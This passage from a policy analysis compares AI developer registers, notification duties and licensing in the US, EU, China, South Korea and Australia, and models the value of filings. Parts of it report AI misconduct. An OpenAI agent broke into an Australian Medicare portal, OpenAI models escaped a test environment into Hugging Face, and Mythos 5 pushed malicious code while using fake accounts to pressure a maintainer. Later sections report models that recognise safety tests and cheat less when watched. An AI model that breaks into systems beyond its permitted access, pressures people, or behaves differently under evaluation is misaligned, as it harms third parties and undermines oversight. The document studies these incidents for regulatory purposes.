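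California's SB 53 has no register. Developers send incident reports and summaries of internal risk assessments to the state's Office of Emergency Services, but no company has to declare that the law covers it. If a company doesn't come forward, officials have to work out from public information whether it has crossed both thresholds. Officials in New York face the same problem when a company ignores that state's register, but failing to register there is an offence.

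Illinois appears to have no register either. Its SB 315 takes effect at the start of 2027. According to Chip Dispatch, the law imposes duties similar to California's and adds independent audits of compliance. An auditor can find omissions from a developer's reports that a register of names would not reveal. But an audit helps only once a company has accepted that the law applies to it.

| | Federal rule proposed in 2024 | New York | California |
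|---|---|---|---|
| Status in December 2026 | Never finalised | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | In force |
| Register of developers | No, but quarterly reports from each company covered | Yes, with a public list of names | No |
| Notice of a training run | Up to six months ahead | None | None |
| Test results | To the government, in confidence | Summaries published at release | Summaries published at release |
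| Report of a safety incident | No separate duty | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days |

### The White House Accord of September 2026

Since January 2025 the federal government has relied mainly on voluntary arrangements. Hess (2026), in *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models*, reported that in July 2026 it was close to finishing a voluntary scheme for evaluating advanced models before release. It was still unclear, Hess noted, which models would count and whether companies could really refuse. A company that takes part necessarily tells the government about its model before the public hears of it, but the government has no right to such notice from a company that stays out.

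On 29 September Trump published the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is his administration's name for AI in general). Six companies signed it: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). They promised internal controls, internal and external audits, and board oversight. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as "police yourselves".

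None of these promises commits a company to notify the government. The audits could produce much of the information that the 2023 order required, and it would be more reliable because an outsider would have checked it. But auditors normally report to the company that pays them, and a company's promise to hire one does not entitle officials to read the findings.

The administration has since set deadlines. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that the companies had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, and that minimum standards for internal controls were due a month later. The White House was considering whether to make the Accord binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026), and bills in Congress would go further by giving the government some power to block a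 model. Until one of these plans becomes law, a developer that has not signed, such as Northlake, has no general duty to tell the federal government before it trains or releases a frontier model.

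## Notification in the European Union and filing in China

If Northlake planned to sell its model in Europe, it would have to notify the European Commission, the EU's executive, before training began. The EU's AI Act requires this of developers of the largest general-purpose models once they know how large a model will be. China requires no notification at the training stage. Its main filing is due before a chatbot opens to the public, and although the law treats this as a filing rather than an approval, companies generally wait for officials to accept it before launching.

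### The EU procedure, step by step

Article 51 of the *EU AI Act* classifies a general-purpose model as one "with systemic risk" if it has high-impact capabilities, meaning that they match or exceed those of the most advanced models, or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of the American figure. Such a run cost tens of millions of euros, according to the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024). The Commission may update the threshold.

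The developer, which the Act calls the "provider", must then send a notice. The European Commission's *Article 52*, which reproduces the official text, sets the deadline at two weeks after the model meets the condition or after "it becomes known that it will be met". The notice need only contain the information that shows this, which for most companies will be an estimate of training compute. One of the Act's recitals, the explanatory paragraphs at the start of an EU law, justifies the early deadline on the grounds that companies set aside computing power long before a run ends, so they can tell in advance that they will pass the threshold. If Northlake commits on 10 January to a run of 2 × 10^26 FLOP, its notice is due by 24 January, five weeks before training starts. Waiting for the model to reach the threshold would gain Northlake little time, because at a steady pace the run would pass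 10^25 FLOP after about six days.

A provider may argue, along with its notice, that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk despite its size. For example, a company might have trained its model so inefficiently that it falls far behind the leading models. The provider must prove that its model is an exception, and the Commission must reject arguments that are too weak. This is harder to prove before the model exists, as Northlake would have to do in January, when it has no test results to offer. Article 52 sets no deadline for the Commission's decision and does not specify the model's status in the meantime. Since Article 51 classifies a model as posing systemic risk as soon as it meets the condition, a cautious provider would carry out the extra duties while it waited.

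The Commission can also classify a model as having systemic risk without being notified of it, even if the model is below 10^25 FLOP. It may do so on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists, using criteria such as the model's size, test scores and number of business users. A provider that disagrees can ask for a reassessment after six months, but only if it has new and objective reasons. The Commission must publish a list of all models with systemic risk and keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets.

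Northlake does not have to wait for any of this before it trains or releases its model, so the EU procedure is a notification duty. The classification brings other duties, such as testing the model, reducing its risks and protecting it against theft.

The Commission will learn far more from those other duties than from the notice. Most of the relevant providers have signed the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary document that sets out one way to comply. Under the code, a signatory has four weeks from its notice to finalize a framework for managing systemic risk, and it must normally give the Commission's AI Office a report on the model by the time of release. If Northlake signed, officials would hear about the size of the run in January, see the framework by the end of February and receive the test results in the summer.

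### How many models the Commission knows about

The public cannot tell how well the notification duty is working. Answering a question about the start of enforcement, the European Commission said that the AI Office had "received information" from providers over the previous year, but did not say how many notices it had received. The Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) gives no number either, and neither statement mentions the list that Article 52 requires.

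Outside figures give only a rough idea of what the total should be. By mid-2025, Epoch AI had identified more than 30 models above 10^25 FLOP. But many of these were already on sale when the duties began, and the AI Office will not supervise models released before 2 August 2025 until August 2027, as The Star's *EU transparency rules for general-purpose AI take effect* (2025) explains. Global Relay's *EU requests leading AI companies to detail security and copyright practices* reports that the office has also written to more than 30 companies since it gained its enforcement powers. That figure includes providers of ordinary general-purpose models, so it is a poor guide to how many have a model with systemic risk.

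### Enforcement since August 2026

For the first year, a provider that failed to notify broke the law but risked no fine. That changed on 2 August 2026. The Commission can now demand documents, examine a model, order a provider to reduce risks and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act enforcement phase begins* (2026). A company with a turnover of €10 billion could face a fine of €300 million, an amount that New York's daily fine for failing to register would take centuries to reach.

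In serious cases the Commission can ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It can do this after the model has gone on sale, whatever the provider wrote in its notice, but the Act doesn't give it a fixed period to object before release.

The AI Office prefers to start with what it calls technical compliance dialogues and uses its formal powers only if these are not enough. The lawyer Andreas Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers in Europe, reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August. He found them more demanding than their title, "Simple request for information", implied. Providers of models with systemic risk had to answer additional questions about their extra duties. In November the Commission went back to OpenAI and Anthropic with questions about recent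 safety incidents, including how many there had been and whether they had affected the EU, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

The Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments, changed other parts of the Act in 2026 but not this procedure. The Commission labels new and amended passages in the consolidated text of 27 July, and Article 52 has no such labels.

### Models that stay inside the company

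In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (Gao, 2026) reports that Brando Benifei, who steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the incident from "a company blog post".

Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers such models. Zhang Ying's legal commentary in Huxiu, *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), points out that the definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. The Act also defines a provider as somebody who puts a model on the market. Together, these definitions suggest that a company could keep a very large model for its own use without ever having to notify the Commission.

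The opposing argument rests on Article 52 itself. The duty to notify begins when a provider knows its model will cross the threshold, which makes little sense unless the duty covers unfinished models. The Commission also tells providers to notify when they know they are developing such a model. This argument is convincing for a company like Northlake that intends to sell its model in Europe, but weaker for a company that has no such plan. One recital says that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant obligations, but recitals only help interpret a law and cannot create a duty that its articles leave out. Until a court or the Commission settles this, officials cannot count on hearing about models that companies develop purely for internal use.

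Even where the duty clearly applies, the Commission depends on the provider to declare its own compute. In an open letter summarised by Uuk, three European research and advocacy groups ask the EU to build the capacity to check such claims. For now, the AI Office has a confidential channel for whistleblowers and another for companies that build products on somebody else's model. Either could reveal a missing notice. Following up tips takes staff, and the office's AI safety unit has only about 40 people, according to a *New York Times* report described in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026).

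### The separate database of high-risk systems

Article 49 of the AI Act creates a second duty that people often confuse with the first. It requires providers of certain high-risk systems, such as software that sorts job applications or marks exams, to register themselves and their systems in an EU database before putting the systems on the market. Anyone can search most of the database, but entries on policing, migration and border control are in a section that only authorities can see.

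Northlake would not enter its model in the database. If a recruitment company used the model to build a tool for sorting job applications, the company would register the tool. Officials would therefore learn about a model's scale from the notice and about where AI systems affect people's lives from the database.

The database will hold little for some time. Gao reports that the Omnibus postponed the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems to 2 December 2027. When the Commission proposed the amendments, it also wanted to reduce the registration requirements for systems that perform only minor tasks in a high-risk field.

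### China's algorithm filing

China's older procedure comes from rules on recommendation algorithms that took effect in March 2022. They cover services with "public opinion attributes or social mobilisation capabilities", a loose phrase for services that can influence what many people think or help them organise. Xie, Ren and Zhou (2026), in *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析*, list the kinds of algorithm covered, including those that generate content, personalise a feed, rank or filter search results, and dispatch work.

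A provider must file within ten working days of launching the service. It gives its name, the field in which it uses the algorithm and a report on its own assessment of the algorithm. Officials then have 30 working days to issue a filing number or explain what is missing. The service is already running by then, so it continues if officials do nothing.

In January 2023, rules on synthetic media extended the filing requirement to tools that generate text, voices, images or video. Xie and colleagues note that these rules also bind companies that supply the technology behind someone else's service, so a model developer could have to file even if it had no app of its own.

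### China's filing for public generative AI services

A second procedure grew out of the Interim Measures for generative AI, which took effect in August 2023. A company that offers its own model to the public files with the national internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, through the regulator's local office. A company whose app calls an already filed model registers only with the local office.

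The regulator publishes running totals, which are the best official figures that any government provides on such a scheme:

| Date | Services filed nationally | Apps registered locally |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2025 | 748 | 435 |
| 31 August 2026 | 1,112 | 731 |
| 31 October 2026 | 1,245 | 955 |

The first row comes from MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026), the second from Yicai's *国家网信办：7月至8月新增124款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026) and the third from the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). Companies completed 497 national filings in the first ten months of 2026, compared with 446 in all of 2025. Beijing had 325 filings by late October, about a quarter of the cumulative national total, according to Qianlong's *北京新增6款已完成备案的生成式人工智能服务* (2026).

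The filing duty has no compute threshold, so the figure of 1,245 is not a count of frontier models. A modest chatbot for a single industry can count the same as the country's most capable model. The Interim Measures also exempt organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. As in the EU, a laboratory could train a powerful model for its own use without filing anything. In China, it would not have to give notice of the training run even if it meant to release the model later.

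### How a Chinese filing came to work as permission

China's written rules do not explicitly require approval. A draft from April 2023 would have made companies apply to the regulator for a security assessment before offering a service to the public. The final Interim Measures dropped the word "before" and require a provider to carry out a security assessment and complete the algorithm filing. The rules for that filing allow ten working days after launch, so a lawyer reading only these texts could conclude that a company may launch its chatbot before filing.

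From the start, companies waited for official clearance before opening their chatbots to the general public. Baidu had kept its chatbot, Ernie Bot, behind a waiting list since March 2023 and opened it to everyone on 31 August, once officials had cleared it. Several competitors did the same that day.

In February 2024 China's cybersecurity standards committee published a technical document that explains how companies should assess a generative AI service for the filing and adds pass marks. The company puts at least 1,000 test questions to its model, and at least 90 percent of the answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95 percent of another set of questions, on subjects it should not discuss. The document also tells companies that build on somebody else's model to choose one that has been filed, so a developer without a filing loses business customers as well as public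 users.

Officials also test the models. In July 2024 the *Financial Times* quoted an employee of a Chinese start-up whose model had failed at the first attempt and passed months later. The company had to guess why it had failed. A developer cannot fail a registration in the strict sense. In February 2026 Beijing officials presented a cut in the average filing time to two months as an achievement and credited one-to-one guidance for applicants, according to GMT8 Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026). Correcting paperwork may take up some of that time, but two months is longer than an office should need just to receive a document.

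The regulator's notice of November 2026 gives companies another reason to wait. Apps already online must display the name of the filed or registered model they use and its filing number or "launch number". A company that has submitted its documents and heard nothing has no number to display. Changes to a service can also require another filing. For example, Yicai's *国家网信办：9月至10月新增133款生成式人工智能服务在国家网信办完成备案* (2026) links to a report that Apple's AI service had completed its filing for use on tablets and laptops.

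Although none of these documents states outright that a service must stay offline until officials accept its filing, together they suggest that a company could not lawfully run a public chatbot if the regulator had not responded. By that test, the procedure is much closer to a licence than to registration. A Chinese company with Northlake's timetable would have to file as soon as training ended in June, and an average wait of two months would take up all the time before its planned release on 1 September.

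Chinese administrative law may explain why the government still calls the process a filing rather than a licence. The Administrative Licensing Law does not allow ministries to create new licences in their own rules, and the Interim Measures are rules of that kind, issued by the internet regulator and six other agencies. The restriction did not cover filings, so officials could introduce one and then make it work much like a permit by setting pass marks and withholding filing numbers, without asking the legislature for a new power. Similar changes have happened in other industries, but this one was unusually fast, taking only months.

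The assessment also offers limited lessons for other governments because much of it concerns political and social content. Convergence Analysis judged in 2024 that China's register served mainly to align algorithms with the Communist Party's agenda. A list of 1,245 accepted services is good evidence that a state can process many filings, but not that the process finds models that could help somebody build a weapon.

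### South Korea's duty to report

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, also requires some developers to report to the government. The requirement applies to AI systems above a compute threshold, which the government set at 10^26 FLOP, subject to further conditions. Developers of these systems must identify and reduce risks throughout the system's life, keep a system for handling safety incidents, and submit the results to the Minister of Science and ICT. The Act does not require them to wait for the minister's approval or give advance notice of a training run, so officials may first learn of a model when they receive these results.

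## Deciding what the information is for

Officials in Brussels, Beijing and Seoul now receive information that AI developers used to keep to themselves, and officials in New York soon will. Supporters of registers want governments to have this information before an emergency forces them to act. It helps only if it would change a decision that somebody in government makes. A designer of a register who can name that person and that decision can work out what to ask developers for, and when.

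Hadfield and colleagues also argued in 2023 that it was not democratically legitimate for companies alone to understand systems that could reshape society, however careful those companies were. Anyone who accepts this might want a register even if officials never acted on the information in it. But the argument supports a public register better than the confidential one they proposed, which would share the companies' knowledge with only a few civil servants. Those civil servants answer to elected politicians, but voters would still know very little about the systems.

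### Five uses and the decisions they could change

The simplest use of the information is knowing whom to call in an emergency. Suppose a power company finds an AI agent inside its network late at night and traces it to a developer. Unless an official has the right number, she has to wait until the developer's office opens to get the agent shut down. The person who answers must also have the authority to stop it. A register helps most when the developer is small or foreign, since an official could find somebody at OpenAI without one.

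Officials can also use a register to apply existing laws. Hadfield and colleagues mention export controls and restrictions on biological weapons. If a filing shows that a developer plans to let a foreign partner hold a copy of its model, an export official can decide whether to warn the developer that it needs a permit. The official has to do this before the developer sends the copy, because nobody can reliably get it back. A company that intends to break the law is unlikely to disclose its plan in a filing, so this use mostly catches honest mistakes. Governments also don't need a register to act against well-known models. The public already had access to Anthropic's Fable and Mythos when the Trump administration restricted them.

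Forecasts could affect when a government starts a slow job, such as replacing the encryption in its computers. A forecast is useful only if it comes early enough for the government to finish the job in time. McKernon and colleagues expect filings to support forecasts based on scaling laws, which are statistical relationships between a model's performance and its size, training data and compute. Compute figures alone would have misled forecasters in 2026, when Anthropic advanced the frontier with models trained on less than 10^26 FLOP. Test scores are a better guide, and researchers already publish many of them for released models. A register would therefore add most to a forecast if it covered unreleased models.

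Lawmakers could use the same filings to decide what later rules should target. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on California's SB 53, describes the "evidence dilemma" they face. Legislating too early may lock in rules that do not work, while waiting may leave people exposed to serious harm. SB 53 is meant to ease the dilemma by producing evidence for later laws, though that evidence could also persuade lawmakers not to regulate something.

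To inform a rule, though, a register has to cover more models than the rule does. New York's legislators could have used a register that started at 10^25 FLOP to see how many models their threshold of 10^26 would miss, but a register that also started at 10^26 would have left those models out.

McKernon and colleagues list rules that a register could support, including outside testing, audits, licences and compulsory off switches. They insist they do not intend the register as a "foot in the door" for excessive regulation, but the list may leave developers unconvinced.

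The last use, building officials' expertise, affects decisions indirectly. Staff who read test results every month should get better at judging companies' claims that their models are safe. McKernon and colleagues add that a shared set of terms would help departments that rarely deal with AI follow the same approach. It is easy to overstate how much officials would learn, though. The UK's AI Security Institute probably learns more by testing models than it could by reading other people's results, and staff who only file names and addresses would learn little about AI.

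### Putting a value on a filing

Economists value information by how much it improves a decision. To apply this to a register, suppose that 5 of every 100 new models are dangerous and that each dangerous model does 100 units of harm. The government can prevent the harm with an intervention that costs 10 units, such as delaying the release while engineers fix the model.

With no information about particular models, the government must treat them all alike. Doing nothing costs an average of 5 per model (5 percent of 100), while intervening every time costs 10, so the government does nothing.

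Now suppose developers file their test results, and officials use them to flag 60 percent of the dangerous models and, by mistake, 10 percent of the safe ones. Out of 100 models, they flag on average 3 of the 5 dangerous ones and 9.5 of the 95 safe ones. Acting on all 12.5 flags costs 125, and the two dangerous models they miss do harm worth 200. The total is 325, or 3.25 per model, so the filings are worth 5 − 3.25 = 1.75 per model.

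The government is right to act on the flags even though about three-quarters of them are false alarms. A flagged model has a 24 percent chance of being dangerous, so the expected loss from leaving it alone is 24, more than twice the loss from intervening. But if the law lets an official act only when a model is more likely than not to be dangerous, she can never act on these flags, and the filings are of no use to her.

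The result changes a good deal with the assumptions:

| Assumption changed | Average cost without filings | Average cost with filings | Value of the filings |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 3.25 | 1.75 |
| Filings identify every dangerous model and raise no false alarms | 5 | 0.5 | 4.5 |
| Officials read only half of the filings | 5 | 4.125 | 0.875 |
| The intervention works only half the time | 5 | 4.75 | 0.25 |
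| The intervention costs 30 | 5 | 5, because flags are not worth acting on | 0 |
| Filings flag only 20% of dangerous models | 5 | 5, because flags are not worth acting on | 0 |
| Public sources already flag the same models | 3.25 | 3.25 | 0 |
| The government has no power to intervene | 5 | 5 | 0 |

Filings also lose their value when officials are already fairly sure what to do. With the other figures unchanged, if fewer than about 2 percent of models are dangerous, the chance that a flagged model is dangerous is still too low to justify intervening. If more than 20 percent are dangerous, the government should intervene on every model, flagged or not, which would be an argument for licensing.

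If one unit is a million dollars, the filings in the original example are worth $1.75 million per model. Each company would have spent about 330 hours a year on the Commerce Department's proposed rule, or $66,000 at $200 an hour. On figures like these, paperwork is a minor objection to a register. It matters much more whether officials can read the filings and have an affordable way to respond. A warning to the people who defend computer networks costs far less than a delayed release, so officials could reasonably send one on much weaker evidence.

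Nobody knows the true figures for AI, and the calculation leaves out some risks and benefits. Thieves might steal the filings, for instance. The information might also help with a decision nobody has thought of yet, and Hadfield and colleagues rely partly on this possibility when they argue that a register would let governments act if AI disrupted the whole economy. That is a fair reason to keep a few basic facts on file, but it would justify almost any question, so it is a poor reason for a long questionnaire.

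### The breach of an Australian health portal

Two events in 2026 show what a government can do with information from AI developers, and how much of that information a register would have supplied. The first began in June, when an internal OpenAI agent without the usual safeguards of public models was researching medical spending. It tried and failed to get private data from one Australian agency, then broke into a statistics website for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public data.

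Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses almost 100 pages of emails and text messages released to parliament to reconstruct what followed. The break-in happened early on 19 June, Australian time. OpenAI's security staff had recorded it by 12 August, after reviewing billions of training and test runs. On 10 September the company emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at an address meant for security tips from the public. Staff found the message almost 36 hours later, during a daily check of the inbox. The Prime Minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard about the break-in nine days after the email arrived.

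The news therefore took about 13 weeks to reach the people who could see its wider importance. OpenAI did not record the breach for up to 54 days, and for another 29 days it knew about the breach but did not tell the Australian government. The government then took nine days to pass the news to those people.

A register of models would have done nothing about the first 54 days. A model used only inside OpenAI would not have had an entry under the design by McKernon and colleagues. A register that covered internal models would have described what the model could do, which might have worried an attentive reader, but it could not have revealed what an agent did on one night in June.

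A deadline for incident reports would address the next 29 days. If New York's 72-hour limit had applied from 12 August, Australia would have known by 15 August. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), OpenAI has said it wanted to finish investigating before giving agencies a detailed account, and that it should have shared its early findings sooner. The same article, citing the *Guardian*, reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, met Australia's acting prime minister that September and did not mention the breach. OpenAI apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) and offered to help work out how developers and governments should disclose such incidents.

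A registration office might have shortened the final nine days. OpenAI wrote to officials and offered to brief them, but Services Australia did not contact it for details until 22 September. The usual argument for collecting contact details, that officials cannot find the developer, therefore does not apply here. OpenAI lacked a proper contact point for reporting bad news, staffed by someone who would recognise what its email meant. A developer that registers with an office knows where to write, and the office has a reason to employ such a person. A government could also set up a contact point like this without a register.

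The information did change decisions. Services Australia began securing the portal within days of opening the email, and at the end of September the government ordered departments to urgently review the security of outdated computer systems, as CNA's *Australia orders government technology stocktake after AI hack* (2026) reported. With a 72-hour deadline, both could have started almost four weeks earlier. The delay probably did little harm this time, since the Prime Minister, Anthony Albanese, said the effect on personal privacy was minor.

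In its *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, Australia's Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet found OpenAI's first disclosure inadequate in both timing and method. It also found that the government had designed its incident procedures for malicious attacks, so agencies struggled to recognise a new kind of incident. The review recommends that the government consider compulsory reporting with deadlines. It also suggests legal protection for developers who report near misses, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026).

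The government accepted the recommendations on 10 November. The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards* (2026) reports that the government will require companies to report breaches and allow independent checks of frontier models, and will create a safety regulator. These plans should deal with the 29 days. The nine days may be harder to deal with, because the weakness behind them was not new. In 2024 the national auditor, ANAO, found Services Australia's arrangements for cyber incidents only "partly effective", according to GovTech Review's *Some agencies unprepared for a significant cyber incident* (2024). ANAO recorded that the agency agreed to ten recommendations.

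### The cryptography findings

The second event went much better, although the companies had no duty to report it. While testing their companies' unreleased models, researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI independently discovered mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptographic methods on which internet security depends. In a joint statement of 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said they had promptly told the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. On 2 December the government had called for a faster move to post-quantum cryptography, which rests on different mathematics and does not share the weaknesses. Both companies moved up their own switch, which had been several years away, to the first half of 2027.

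A register of released models would have contained nothing about this, because neither company had released the models. Governments would have learned from notices of training runs that large models were coming, but not what researchers would later find with them. A duty to file test results before release would have produced the findings eventually, but no sooner than the companies volunteered them.

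A register that covered unreleased models might have helped officials deal with the other developers. When two laboratories independently find the same kind of weakness, a third can too, so officials estimating how long it will stay secret need to know who else has a model that good. The register would give them a list of American developers to call and ask whether they had found the weaknesses and whether they had restricted access to their models. It would leave out developers abroad, and the joint statement warns that American laboratories are not the only ones doing research.

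The episode is also weak evidence that voluntary reporting is enough. The two companies reported a discovery that reflected well on their models and threatened systems they use themselves. That same year, OpenAI waited four weeks to report a break-in by its own agent. Companies may well be slower to share embarrassing findings than impressive ones, and a legal duty to report matters most when the finding is embarrassing.

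Officials had public information they could use to forecast the problem. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), published in July, described two attacks that researchers had found with an earlier model. One significantly weakened HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and the other worked against a cut-down version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither affected systems in use, but together they gave four months' warning that AI had become good at this kind of work.

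Once the government had the facts, it had trouble explaining them. On 2 December, three federal bodies, including the National Security Agency (NSA), said they saw no immediate and widespread threat. The same day, the NSA's own notice called the discoveries "a significant threat" to systems protecting sensitive information, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026). *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) described a week of conflicting warnings that unsettled markets. More filings would not have helped, because the agencies already knew about the weaknesses and needed to agree on what to say.

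### How a register fails, and the signs of failure

A register can grow for years, with companies filing on time, while nobody uses it. An office can check whether staff read the filings by recording when someone first opens each one and how often staff write back with a question. If they ask no questions for a year, they are probably not reading closely. As a stricter test, another department can submit a dummy filing with an obvious error, such as a training run that would need more chips than the company owns, and see how long staff take to notice.

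Often the cause is a shortage of staff. McKernon and colleagues warn that the agency in charge may not get the money it needs, and New York's office announced its first full-time employee little more than three months before its law takes effect. There are so few frontier developers that a few specialists can read every entry. Incident reports are harder to plan for, since a bad month could bring dozens, and a duty to report near misses would bring more. According to *Trust but Verify*, California still has to decide how to sort these reports. An office that handles them in order of arrival will eventually leave an urgent one waiting behind trivial ones. It can catch this by tracking how long the most serious reports wait.

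Some filings contain only information the government already has. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced that its Astra model had reached the company's "critical" threshold for cybersecurity and that it would at first give only trusted testers access to the model's strongest abilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). A form repeating this a week later would have given officials no new information. An office can check for this problem by taking a sample of entries and crossing out everything that also appears in press releases, published test reports and filings to other agencies. What remains is the information that only the register provides. Repeating public information still has some value if the law punishes false filings, because a company will usually be more careful on an official form than in an advertisement.

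The worst case is that an official sees a danger in a filing but has no power to act on it. Before launching a register, a government can check for this gap by writing beside each question on the form which official will use the answer, what she might decide and which law allows that decision. If nobody can fill in these details for a question, lawmakers should either drop it or give an official the missing power. After the launch, the office running the register can publish a yearly count of the decisions that filings changed, such as warnings sent or inquiries opened. The count need not name any company, so even a confidential register could give the public some evidence of its use.

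## Choosing between registration and a licence

If registration gives an official no power to act on a danger she sees in a filing, she might wish her government had chosen licensing. People who still prefer registration argue mainly that nobody yet knows how to decide a licence application, and that developers and the public would suffer while officials learned how.

### Whether safety tests can decide a licence

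An applicant for a licence has to meet a standard. Cars, for example, must pass crash tests, which work because engineers know how cars collide. As Guha and colleagues point out, a general-purpose model has no single use for a test to imitate, so a regulator would have to set a standard without knowing what people will do with the model. Carpenter and Ezell add that even defining the product would be hard, and that the uncertainty about harms from AI is too great for ordinary estimates of risk.

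Models often recognise that they are being tested, and this problem has become more serious since the first register proposals. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* reports that when the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Claude Opus 4.6, the model recognised four out of five evaluations as tests. The previous version recognised 72 percent. Opus 4.6 mentioned its suspicion in only 2.3 percent of interactions, down from 11 percent, so testers who read transcripts get little warning. *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) reports similar findings for Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro.

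A model's awareness of being tested matters if it changes how the model behaves. In Anthropic's audit of Mythos 5.2, investigators used tools that read a model's internal activity, and a judge scored what they found. The judge found that awareness of being tested had shaped a real choice in 43 percent of transcripts, compared with 32 to 36 percent for three earlier models. But Anthropic gave little idea of how much the model's behaviour changed or in which direction, as the forum writer cheema (2026) complains in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*.

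A small experiment suggests that the effect can be large. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Anthropic's Fable 5.2 a task designed to tempt it to cheat, then repeated the task with an added line saying that the environment measured agents' behaviour. The cheating rate fell from 34 percent to 7 percent. For the earlier Fable 5.1, it fell only from 57 to 53 percent. The author calls the result tentative, and it covers a single task, but a licensing examiner who saw only the 7 percent would have badly underestimated the model's tendency to cheat.

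Tests can also make a model look worse than it is. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how six models handled warnings and restrictions in OpenAI's safety tests and in comparable real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for changed its results substantially. Correct and incorrect descriptions of the purpose had opposite effects. An examiner relying on such tests could therefore refuse a licence to a safe model as well as grant one to a dangerous model.

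A misjudgement of this kind reached real people in July 2026, when Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a software project during a cybersecurity evaluation at UK AISI and created fake accounts to press the project's maintainer into accepting it. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) states that no real-world harm resulted. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the evaluation in simulation. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model seems to believe that nothing is real.

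A passed test deserves less trust if dangerous models can recognise the test and behave well during it. Suppose that 5 percent of models are dangerous, and that a test catches 80 percent of the dangerous ones and wrongly fails 1 percent of the safe ones. A model that passes then has about a 1 percent chance of being dangerous, and one that fails has an 81 percent chance. Now suppose that dangerous models recognise the test four times out of five and always pass when they do. A failure still raises the chance of danger from 5 percent to 46 percent, but a pass only lowers it to 4.3 percent. If the test also fails 10 percent of safe models instead of 1 percent, because they misread its purpose, even a failure only raises the chance to about 8 percent.

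A licence based on how a model behaves in tests permits release only if the model passes. The 2026 evidence therefore strengthens the case against this kind of licence.

Supporters of licensing can answer that a model should stay unreleased if nobody can show it is safe. That is consistent, but it amounts to a ban until testing improves, and officials under pressure to approve something would probably rely on tests they knew to be weak. A better answer is that a licence need not depend on the model's behaviour. Anderljung's group suggested making a licence to develop frontier models conditional on protection against theft, a risk assessment before training and good incident records. An inspector can check whether a company guards its weights properly, even if the model can tell when it is being tested.

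Weak tests also make a register less useful, since many designs ask for test results. They don't affect the value of registering other facts, such as training compute and who holds the weights.

The argument that tests are too immature for licensing may not last, either. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a pilot in which six Apollo evaluators will spend four months inside OpenAI, studying models during training, testing and internal use. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a separate six-week review of OpenAI's alignment tests. Evaluators who observe a model doing ordinary work depend less on staged tests, and a licensing office with that access would have much better evidence.

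### Cost, delay and competition

Filing a form takes a company days or weeks of staff time and need not delay a release. Approval can take much longer. Guha and colleagues cite a median review time of 2.8 years for US drug applications between 1986 and 1992. By 2018 the median for standard applications had fallen to 10.1 months, though researchers found that the time saved may have come from relying on weaker evidence. If Northlake, the hypothetical developer, applied in July and waited ten months, its September release would slip to the following May. Stanford HAI's *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem* estimates that the government would also need months, if not years, to create an agency and its standards.

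The obvious objection is that a licence is meant to impose a wait, and a short wait may do little harm. In *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, even Lorica (2026), who is wary of new AI rules, considers short delays to complete safety testing a reasonable compromise.

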